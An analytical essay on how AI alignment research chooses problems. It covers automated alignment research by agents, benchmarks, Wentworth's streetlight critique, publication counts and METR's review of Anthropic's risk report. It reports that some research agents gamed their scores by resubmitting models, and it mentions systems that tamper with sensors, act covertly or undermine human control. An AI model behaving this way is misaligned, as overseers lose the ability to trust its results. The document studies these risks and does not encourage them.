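A technique protects people only if developers use it. Suppose a cheap technique has a 90 percent chance of adoption and would prevent 30 percent of disasters if adopted, while an expensive one has a 10 percent chance of adoption and would prevent 80 percent. On average, the cheap one would prevent 27 percent of disasters and the expensive one 8 percent. A researcher who cares only about safety could reasonably work on the cheap technique, unless many others are already doing so or the expensive one could become much cheaper.

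Dung and Mai do not expect private companies to pay for Scientist AI or iterated amplification, because a company that did so could fall behind its competitors. They suggest public funding instead, and prefer Scientist AI because it does not need people to label or split up tasks. The public money from Canada and Germany should be enough for the smaller experiments, but it is well short of the billions that Bengio thinks a full-scale model would need.

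As a guardrail, Scientist AI could roughly double the computation a company needs, since it would have to build and run a second model of similar ability. That is ten times the tax that Jan Leike thought might be prohibitive in a competitive market. But Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a guardrail might need less computation than the system it watches, because it specialises in predicting harm. He added that some companies already use a full-scale language model as a monitor, at about the same cost, so their extra expense would be mostly in developing the new monitor and much less in running it.

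## Automated alignment research: what happens when progress must be measurable

It could take years and billions of dollars to find out how well a full-scale Scientist AI works, but a researcher who changes a model's post-training can often get a score the same day. Long before there were chatbots, quick scores influenced which methods people worked on. They may matter more now that AI agents can do research by themselves, at least when a program can score the results.

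### How benchmarks steer a field

Machine-learning researchers usually compare methods on a benchmark. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a benchmark consists of a learning problem, a dataset split into training and evaluation parts, a measure of success, and a public leaderboard. In the MNIST benchmark, for example, the problem is to recognise handwritten digits and the measure is accuracy. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had the authority and the money to make benchmarking the normal way of doing AI research.

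The statistician David Donoho argues in *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) that some fields advance so fast because their researchers share data, code and scores. He calls the result "frictionless reproducibility", which lets researchers build on each other's work almost immediately. A researcher can download the leading method in the morning, change one part of it, and know by evening whether the change helped.

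Bernard Koch and David Peterson argued in 2024 that benchmarks had also produced a scientific monoculture. According to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), they thought that if scientists need the highest accuracy to publish in the best venues, their safest choice is to make small improvements to a proven method. Several other approaches, such as support vector machines and Bayesian networks, faded quickly after deep learning took off around 2014. Koch and Peterson partly blame the benchmarks, which suited deep learning because the scores of deep learning models rise reliably with scale.

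The older approaches may have been worse, though, and deep learning was once the neglected option. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that deep learning carried a lot of stigma until it got striking results on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. He thinks that without such benchmarks, deep learning might have taken many more years to win people over.

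Both accounts can be right. A benchmark helps a neglected method that already scores well, but does little for one that needs five years of development before it can score well. It also gives nobody a reason to pursue a goal it doesn't measure.

### Agents that compete for a score

Alignment researchers have benchmarks for failures such as sycophancy, deception and giving in to jailbreaks. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could use these benchmarks to do alignment research without human help. They chose ten failures and studied each in an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

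For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, starting from a literature survey written by other agents. Each agent repeatedly picked a method, described it in a short paper, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and received a score from a separate program. It then posted the result and the code to a forum, where the other agents could build on them. The agents could not train on benchmark questions or copy a stronger model's answers.

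The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.7 closes 0.1 / 0.4, or 25 percent, of the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of this percentage across three to five benchmarks. If a method closes 25, 30 and 36 percent of the gap on three benchmarks, its overall score is (0.25 × 0.30 × 0.36)^(1/3), or 30 percent. If it makes no progress on one of them, its score is zero, so an agent could not score well by specialising in a single benchmark.

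The agents made progress on all ten failures. In each case their top method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further tests still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced nearly all the failures in audits with Petri, a tool in which one AI system invents scenarios and converses with the model under test. The improvements were only partial. In two comparisons on sycophancy, the full system closed 23 and 29 percent of the gap.

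The methods probably also reduced the models' general ability, a loss known as a safety tax. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged general ability, but their check could miss a drop of about 11 points. On an instruction-following test, all ten final models scored lower than the originals, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop is within the margin of error, but a drop in all ten models is unlikely to be due to chance.

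### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety for ideas on seven of the failures. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it.

The agents were also cheap. Five agents working for the full 48 hours, at about $4 an hour each, cost $960, not counting the GPUs. Eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200 at the study's rate of $150 an hour.

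Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison gives the agents an advantage. The human researchers could not revise an idea after seeing its score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general ability. Even experienced people often need several attempts, so this result is better evidence that feedback is valuable than that the agents had better ideas.

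Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results either. Chen and colleagues found that 30 runs that began this way did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

### What the agents chose to try

Without guidance, the agents mostly used methods that were already popular. For sycophancy, 98 percent of their attempts trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95 percent used preference optimization, mostly DPO. On two other failures, however, the agents switched from supervised fine-tuning to preference optimization once it scored better.

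The rules had already excluded some alternatives. Half an hour on one GPU is enough for fine-tuning but not for pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues filtered dangerous knowledge out of pretraining text, and a single one of their runs took about 30,000 times as much computing time. An agent therefore could not have tested whether the best solution lay in pretraining.

In two extra experiments, Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge considered novel. The novelty rating of the winning method rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. Human ideas had averaged 36 and 41, so they were no more novel than the agents' original winning methods. The novel methods did at least as well as the conventional ones on the benchmarks. In the Petri audits, the novel method for power seeking did much better than the conventional one, but the one for sycophancy did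 worse. Two cases are weak evidence about whether novelty improves results, but they suggest that people can get agents to explore simply by requiring novelty.

An agent can also try to raise its score without improving the model. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted the same model to get a higher score by chance. None of the reported results came from these 39 attempts.

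The study closest to real use had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet raised the early version's alignment score to 65 percent, while the version Anthropic released scored 72 percent. But Sonnet was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced this score, and the audit covered only the ten failures. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether any of their improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which seems to have erased much of the benefit of alignment stories at OpenAI.

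### Judging proposals without running them

Researchers often have to choose a project before they have any results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI models do this. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four people read each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

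At first, the researchers' preferences between proposals for the same question matched their colleagues' only 53 percent of the time, where guessing would give about 50. After discussion, agreement reached 68 percent for judgements made with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only confident judgements in which the scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs of proposals, and they estimate that another expert would agree with the label on a pair 77 percent of the time.

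The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60 percent of the labels. None of the others was clearly better than chance, and the lowest score was about 41 percent. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the ranking means little.

Claude Opus 4.8, the model behind Chen and colleagues' successful agents, was one of the models that did no better than chance at telling which of two proposals an expert would prefer. It could find good methods, however, when it could try 150 of them and see the scores. This feedback probably explains part of the difference.

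TASTE is weaker evidence about the quality of the models' judgement. Before the discussions, the researchers had 90 minutes for fifteen proposals, or six minutes each. A reader of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The labels also record what experts prefer, and nobody has checked whether the preferred proposals lead to better research. If long-term promise is as hard to rank as some philosophers believe, a model that disagrees with the experts could be right.

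Some of the models' mistakes also look fixable. Fable 5 got 69 percent right on the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, so it must have done very badly on the other 18. The models tended to favour whichever proposal answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

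### Which research gets faster

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" research, they check whether a clear measurement improved. In normal science, they ask fuzzier questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed, but they can test their ideas against data or proofs. In conceptual research, they can only think and argue. His examples of conceptual research include philosophy, predictions about the distant future, and the original proposals for debate and iterated amplification, which researchers could not usefully test at the time.

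Good evaluation makes research easier to automate because developers can train a model on the results, or at least find out which versions of the model work. Carlsmith is therefore most worried about conceptual research, where people have often failed to agree. He is not certain it will be harder to automate, though, because it doesn't have to wait for experiments.

Suppose a benchmark project and a conceptual project each take a researcher ten weeks. Judging whether the result is any good takes half a week of the benchmark project and five weeks of the conceptual one. If agents do everything except this judging, and do it almost instantly, the projects will take half a week and five weeks. The conceptual project will then take ten times as long as the benchmark project, so under Peirce's rule, which compares chance of success with time, it would have to be ten times as likely to succeed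 before she should try it first. Automation therefore speeds up both projects but gives her a much stronger reason to choose the benchmark.

This would do little harm if measurable research is what the field most needs. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that it is, at least for the next step. He thinks developers can probably build AI systems that match the best human experts at alignment research mainly by doing much more empirical work of the current kind, without any major conceptual advance. Those systems could then help with the conceptual problems.

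Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues are less optimistic in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They argue that alignment research includes many important tasks that people cannot supervise well, so agents could produce a convincing safety assessment with a critical mistake, even without trying to deceive anyone. Developers who wrongly believe they have a solution will then release a system that they could have held back if they had known they had none.

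Carlsmith discusses one such question, what counts as manipulation, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*. A system that could predict people's reactions far better than any advertiser would constantly have to decide which ways of influencing them were acceptable. People might not understand a case well enough to judge it, and the system's explanation could itself be manipulative. A benchmark could collect today's easy cases, but success on those would be weak evidence about the hard ones.

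Automation may also speed up capabilities research more than alignment research. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* points out that people can ultimately measure capabilities by things like revenue, whereas measuring alignment depends on fallible human judgement. Carlsmith's reply to this kind of worry is that many profitable areas, from business strategy to biology, require companies to evaluate work that is hard to measure, so they will spend heavily on learning how. But he accepts that they might learn too late. Chen and colleagues have a related concern about failures that appear only after a model has worked on a task for days, because each test would take far longer than their half-hour training runs.

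### What cheap labour could make affordable

Cheap AI labour could also help methods that people have neglected because of the work involved. Agents might split up the tasks for iterated amplification or rewrite the training text for a Scientist AI. They could also write the missing software for an unusual type of model or chip, so that a researcher doesn't have to spend three months on it before testing her idea.

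The same applies to exploration. In the streetlight model, people stay with a decent option because they would personally lose more by exploring than they would gain. An agent costs only $4 an hour, so a laboratory that runs five could assign one to work only on neglected methods.

This argument is strongest for methods that need a lot of labour and produce results that can be tested. It is weaker for pretraining, where most of the cost is computation, and agents that propose more experiments may increase the competition for chips. It also doesn't help much when only people can judge the result. If an agent splits a million tasks for iterated amplification, a person still has to check whether it split them well.

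Carlsmith suggests using automated empirical research to improve judgement. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can reproduce those results using the model. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test which kinds of AI assistance help people find them. Such experiments would make part of the problem of evaluating conceptual work measurable, though success on planted mistakes might not carry over to mistakes that nobody knows about.

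### Evidence that would help to decide

Laboratories could measure whether automation favours work that can be scored quickly by recording how many hours of human time each kind of project takes as agents improve, and what share of the agents' computing budget it receives. If the cost of building a prototype of iterated amplification fell as fast as the cost of a new fine-tuning method, the case for cheap labour would look much stronger. It would look weaker if agents became ten times cheaper and laboratories used them only to run ten times as many fine-tuning experiments.

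Researchers could test whether a preference for scoreable work does harm by storing the agents' best methods now and trying them later on failures that have no benchmark yet. They could also carry out both proposals from a sample of the TASTE pairs, including some that experts rejected, and have people who don't know the original scores judge the results a few years later. That would be slow and expensive, and the new judges might disagree about the results as much as the original judges did about the proposals.

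## Does the field as a whole favour easy problems?

AI agents give researchers a new reason to prefer work that can be scored quickly, but the charge that alignment research favours easy problems is older. John Wentworth made it bluntly in December 2024 in *The Field of AI Alignment*, which compares most of the field to a drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight because the light is better there. Wentworth took the charge as given. He wrote that answering every defence researchers offer would take hundreds of pages, so he linked to other people's arguments and used the post to explain how the field could have got into this state.

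### How a field could drift towards easy work

Wentworth's explanation is mostly about selection. He imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob, who each have a few months to spend on a problem. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI to report what it knows even when people cannot check the answer. She learns why this is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to AI governance. Bob works on debate and produces some small results. Wentworth thinks these results do nothing for the problems that matter, but Bob feels that he is making progress and funders can see his output, so he carries on.

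A field can come to favour easy problems even if nobody in it prefers them. Suppose 100 people start on a hard problem and 100 on an easy one, and funders renew a grant only if the researcher gets a result that year. If 10 percent of the first group and 60 percent of the second get a result each year, then after two years one person is still working on the hard problem and 36 on the easy one. The funders may also have cut the more valuable group. If a hard result is worth ten times as much as an easy one, the hard group's 10 results in the first year were worth as much as 100 easy ones, and the easy group produced only 60.

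Wentworth accepts that the easy problems could be the right ones. Selection for easy problems would fill the field with easy work either way, so the amount of easy work does not show whether that work is valuable.

Wentworth uses debate as his example of easy work, which is a little surprising because Dung and Mai treat it as one of the more expensive proposals. They were thinking of what debate would cost a developer to use, while Wentworth was thinking of how soon a newcomer studying it could produce results.

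Companies may also select ideas that suit them. In another of Wentworth's stories, a chief executive called Sam wants to win the race to build advanced AI but needs a safety strategy. Eliezer tells him that alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing. Paul holds a view that might justify racing in some circumstances. Sam adopts Paul's view, and the version that spreads through the company is even more favourable to racing than Paul's own. The names presumably allude to Sam Altman of OpenAI, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development, and Paul Christiano. Wentworth gives no evidence that any company made its decision this way. But when experts disagree and a company would profit if one of them were right, the prospect of profit probably has some influence on whom the company believes.

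Wentworth doubts that selection explains everything, because he sees even newcomers turn away from hard problems. He calls this "flinching away" and illustrates it with Carol, who also studies eliciting latent knowledge. Carol realises that a system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, so some failures would leave no trace. She wonders for a few seconds how to manage without trusting the sensors, sees no way to begin, and goes back to something easier. Afterwards she may tell herself she is solving a simplified version of the problem, or that near-term AI systems will solve the rest. Wentworth thinks that most often she doesn't ask whether her work would help with a superintelligent system, because the people around her treat it as useful.

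This explanation is much harder to test than selection. Wentworth admits that he is speculating about other people's thinking and that they would find this unfair. He also holds that someone who is flinching will always find another rationalisation, so no reason a researcher gives for her choice could count as evidence against his explanation.

He blames the present situation mainly on recruitment through university effective altruism clubs, which bring in fairly typical science undergraduates. He proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a postdoctoral physicist, who he thinks can see a way into the hard problems, and letting them form a mostly separate community. One reader who shared much of his frustration had met extremely able people who could probably make progress on hard problems but had not thought much about which solutions would help. If such people are common,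 recruiting for technical skill would produce more research on hard problems, but not necessarily more relevant research.

### Problems that company leaders can see

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, divides safety problems into legible and illegible ones. A legible problem is one that company leaders and policymakers can understand and recognise as unsolved. Illegible problems are obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. Leaders are unlikely to release a system with an unsolved legible problem, but they may well release one with an illegible problem because they don't know they should wait.

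Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems may do little good, or even harm, because it brings forward the release of AI systems. Suppose a company will release a system once it has solved the problems its leaders know about, which will take six years. A few other researchers need five years to solve a problem the leaders don't know about, so they would finish in time. If many newcomers join the work on the known problems and finish it in three years, the company will release its system two years before the other problem is solved. Dai therefore thinks that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

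A legible problem can still be very hard. Everybody can see that users trick models into giving harmful answers, and developers have not managed to stop it. So Dai's argument would count against some difficult work that Wentworth's would not.

The argument depends on leaders holding a system back until a problem is solved, and there is some evidence that they do. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety after a wave of incidents in which models misbehaved. But slowing a training run is a much smaller step than delaying a release until somebody has solved the problem. If competition would lead a company to release the system anyway, solving a visible problem prevents harm without making the release any earlier.

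Dai also recognises that Christiano's defence of RLHF suggests a reply, which is that researchers may need to solve a legible problem before a less legible one. Dai would then ask how strong this dependence is, and whether there are even less legible problems that would be safer to work on.

### The case for workable problems

In his 1986 talk "You and Your Research", which scientists still quote when they discuss what to work on, the mathematician Richard Hamming argued that a problem is important only if there is a reasonable way to attack it. Time travel, teleportation and antigravity would have enormous consequences, but he did not count them as important problems because nobody knew how to start.

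Hamming's criterion supports Alice's decision to stop. But in the same talk he criticised scientists who spend their time on work they don't think is important or likely to lead to something important. He observed that great scientists keep perhaps 10 to 20 important problems in mind and wait for a new idea for how to approach one. On that advice, Alice should write down what she learned and return to the problem when something changes.

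Nobody will be harmed if physicists never work out antigravity, but a delay in solving alignment could do great harm if developers build systems that people cannot supervise and nobody yet knows how to make them safe. Hamming's advice to choose problems one has a way to attack helps scientists find productive work, but a problem that nobody can attack may still lead to disaster.

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside made a more detailed case for workable problems in 2022. They recommended looking for areas between order and chaos, because researchers in a completely chaotic area cannot tell whether they are making progress, while in a completely orderly one others have already found the easy results. Designing the first measurement of something is a good example of work in between, since it turns a vague worry into a problem on which many people can make progress.

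They criticised research that assumes a superintelligent system and then requires proof that it is safe. Such research gets hardly any feedback and can overlook measures that would work on the less powerful systems that come first. In their view, making a system 99.99 percent safe instead of 99.9 percent safe is very valuable, even though it falls short of a guarantee.

Hendrycks and Woodside wanted safety research to be workable, but also to avoid making AI systems more capable in general, and they asked researchers to measure its effect on general capabilities. For example, image classifiers tend to get better at noticing unfamiliar inputs as they get more accurate, so a researcher could report progress on safety just by building a more accurate classifier. But if the trend continued, even a perfectly accurate classifier would score only about 0.88 at noticing unfamiliar inputs, where 0.5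 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so somebody has to work on the safety problem separately.

This second condition excludes some of the easiest work. Hendrycks and Woodside advised against training models on people's preferences about how to do general tasks, because people prefer smarter answers. Companies use RLHF to do much the same kind of training. One can therefore defend choosing workable problems without defending the field's most popular method.

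In a reply to Wentworth, another alignment researcher called much of what he describes an efficient way to set priorities, and argued that choosing tractable problems is a mistake only if people ignore relevance. Two of Carol's supposed excuses are also standard techniques. Mathematicians often add an assumption to understand a problem, or solve an easier version first, and engineers have solved many complicated problems this way, though they do have to return to the hard version eventually.

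The same researcher pointed out that many "core hard problems" are not yet problems that anyone can work on. For example, someone has to turn the observation that nobody knows what is going on inside a neural network into specific tasks before even a very skilled physicist can make progress. One such task is to edit a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. A researcher can start on this and find out whether she has succeeded.

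The reply agreed that bad incentives distort research and blamed them more than a lack of talent. Researchers often exaggerate how realistic their assumptions are to get published. Better remedies would be to pay people more when their results are hard to see, and to create workshops for progress that ordinary conferences would not recognise.

Such changes could have a large effect on selection. In the example with 200 researchers, suppose funders also renew the grants of half the people who fail, choosing those who best explain what went wrong. After two years, about 30 people are still working on the hard problem and 64 on the easy one. The hard problem's share of the remaining researchers is 32 percent instead of 3 percent. Funders would need to tell useful failures from useless ones, which may be difficult when they know less about the problem than the applicant does.

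### Theory can be a streetlight too

Researchers who try to solve the hard problems directly can spend years on the wrong thing. The reply to Wentworth gives the main alignment agendas of 2018 as an example, because many had made little progress by 2024. By its writer's uncertain estimate, researchers once spent about 30 percent of their time on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose.

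Much of that work came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that Yudkowsky co-founded. The writer of the reply understood that MIRI's leaders around 2012 thought several problems needed solving, and concentrated on decision theory partly because it was the one they could best hire for. If this is correct, MIRI was also choosing by tractability. Proving theorems about ideal agents is a kind of visible progress, even if the theorems never help anyone build a safe system.

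Theorists also disagree about which problems are the hard ones. The lists that Wentworth links to differ from each other, and Christiano has published 27 disagreements with Yudkowsky's list. This is a serious problem for the claim that the field is avoiding the real bottleneck, because it is hard to show that people are working on the wrong problems without knowing roughly which ones are right. The claim does not require complete agreement, though. For example, a method that depends on people spotting bad answers will miss faults that people cannot spot, whatever the rest of the solution looks like.

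In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) doubts that there is one problem to solve. People's values conflict and change, partly under the influence of AI systems, so there is no fixed target for alignment. Even if there were one, computer scientists have proved that no general procedure can check every sufficiently powerful program against it. Systems that behave well individually can also behave badly as a group. Großmann was arguing against MIRI's position that people should stop developing AI until somebody has solved alignment, which treats alignment as something researchers can finish.

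If Großmann is right, the most ambitious theorists may be looking for solutions that do not exist. But the proofs are about the worst case, and a developer only has to check the system it has built. Großmann accepts that researchers can solve narrow problems under restricted conditions. The argument is more convincing against a permanent, general guarantee than against making a particular system much safer.

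### What researchers publish

Counting papers is one way to test whether the field favours easy problems. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It put 31 under improving human feedback, 19 under mechanistic interpretability, 10 under robustness to unusual inputs and 9 under safety evaluations. The other seven topics had 11 papers between them.

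Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found 2,182 on the alignment and security of highly capable AI. Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training made up 72 percent of them. The two studies have some topics in common:

| Topic | Company papers | Conference papers |
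|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 19 (24%) | 761 (35%) |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 19 (0.9%) |
| Model organisms | 1 (1%) | 3 (0.1%) |
| Control | 0 | 2 (0.1%) |

The concentration of papers is striking, but it does not match the division between easy and hard problems very well. Control means limiting the harm a model could do even if it has bad intentions. Researchers can test control methods on current models, so difficulty does not obviously explain the lack of papers. The company category for human feedback includes debate and iterated amplification as well as ordinary RLHF, so its total of 31 papers is little guide to how many address problems beyond human judgement.

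In Silva's figures, agent foundations, the most theoretical topic, fell from 17.6 percent of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6 percent in 2025. This supports Wentworth less strongly than it first appears to, because the number of papers on the topic went from six (of 34) to about eight (of 1,282). Theorists did not stop publishing at these conferences, but nearly all the growth was in other topics, as one would expect if newcomers preferred those topics or had better prospects in them.

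Both counts miss a lot of work. Delaney and colleagues could not include unpublished research, and companies may have commercial or security reasons to keep some of it private. Silva left out workshop papers, and theorists often publish on forums instead of at conferences. Counts also go out of date quickly. *AI safety* (2020), an earlier count, found that reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what people wanted, received less attention than other topics. Models now do it often enough for people to study it directly, and it has become a common subject of experiments, including Kenton and colleagues' work on debate.

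### What the counts show about motives

A count cannot show why people chose their topics. Mechanistic interpretability could be popular because researchers avoid harder problems, or because they expect it to help solve them. Delaney and colleagues mention a more ordinary reason for its popularity among academics, who can do it without the largest models and easily turn the results into papers.

Delaney and colleagues looked at whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulations or make its products more useful. RLHF stops a chatbot from insulting customers and makes it more helpful. Debate and iterated amplification were too undeveloped to do either. These incentives fit the pattern Wentworth describes, although they are inferred from a company's situation and do not show what its researchers were thinking. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance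 Research* (2025) found that companies' safety research concentrated on testing, evaluation and alignment, and that little of it covered risks that appear after release. This is harder to explain by ease alone, since a company has much better access than outsiders to data about how people use its products.

Silva, who was studying why safety research pays so little attention to racism, instead attributes the field's narrow scope to whose suffering it regards as a catastrophe. About 94 percent of the safety papers used automated metrics, and only about 1 percent studied people, compared with about 10 percent of AI ethics papers. Automated tests are also much cheaper than studies with people, so tractability could explain part of the difference. Wentworth and Silva would probably disagree about almost everything the field should do instead, but both can cite its concentration on measuring models.

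Surveys give more direct evidence of motives because they ask researchers what they believe. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports answers from about 125 alignment researchers, collected for AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research. According to an open letter by AE Studio, fewer than one in ten thought that current methods would solve the core problem before artificial general intelligence arrives. The letter promotes the company's own research, and the respondents were volunteers, some from informal organisations and training programmes. Still, the figure makes it unlikely that most researchers work on current methods because they think those methods are enough.

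Researchers who expect today's methods to fail may still work on them in good faith, because they think improving these methods is the best way to find better ones. This was Christiano's argument for RLHF. They might also be choosing whatever will get their next grant. To tell these motives apart, someone could follow a few hundred new researchers for several years, recording what they wanted to work on, what they switched to and what funders had told them. Rejected grant applications would be especially useful, because published papers come only from projects that survived.

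Researchers' stated reasons for particular choices are also better evidence than counts. For example, the OpenAI researchers who tested midtraining said they chose it partly because developers would be more likely to adopt it, a reason unrelated to flinching from hard problems.

Funders can support neglected work without first settling the question of motives. Delaney and colleagues expected model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design to progress slowly without money from governments, philanthropists or universities. They were probably too pessimistic about model organisms, since Anthropic researchers have built several, including one with a secret goal that Samuel Marks and colleagues asked others to investigate. The money that Canada and Germany promised LawZero is the kind of support Delaney and colleagues had in mind for safety by design.

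Neglect is only part of the case for funding an approach. Delaney and colleagues deliberately left out how promising each approach was, and warned that their figures alone were not enough to identify good opportunities. But they suggested that funders should sometimes back unlikely projects with very large benefits, and that research on risks that other methods do not address is especially valuable. The second suggestion follows from the danger that popular safeguards will all fail together.

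### Why present models appear fairly safe

If researchers have mostly worked on the wrong problems, the results might not yet show it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Anthropic considered the models unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, thought it very unlikely that they had severe hidden misalignment in all situations, and expected its safeguards to prevent much of the remaining harm.

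METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to alignment training and safeguards. In their view, Anthropic was nowhere near confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not sure that its methods would have revealed a higher risk. The review was fairly light and based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but did not remove anything.

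It matters why the risk is low, because capabilities are growing. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model to have dangerous aims (a 20 percent chance), to be able to carry them out (1 percent) and to get past the safeguards (50 percent). The overall risk is then 0.1 percent. If a later model has a 50 percent chance of being able to carry out its aims and nothing else changes, the risk is 5 percent. It would have risen even though the alignment methods were as good as before and the earlier estimate was accurate.

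Low risk today is poor evidence that current alignment methods will be good enough for more capable models. Jurkovic and colleagues' conclusion does not show that the methods will fail, either. RLHF and its successors might keep working, and the safeguards might improve along with the models. Nor does it show that the field should have put its effort into debate or theory, since nobody has tested those nearly as much on models this capable.

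It is also unclear how long limited capability will keep the risk low. METR had much more access to Anthropic's private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

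How worrying this is depends partly on how hard the remaining problems are. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, observes that Anthropic looks very good to people who think its approaches can solve these problems, and that if they can't, the outlook is grim for every developer. Better measurements could help to decide between these views, but Cotra points out that there are no settled ways to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has made the models safer or only better at the benchmarks.
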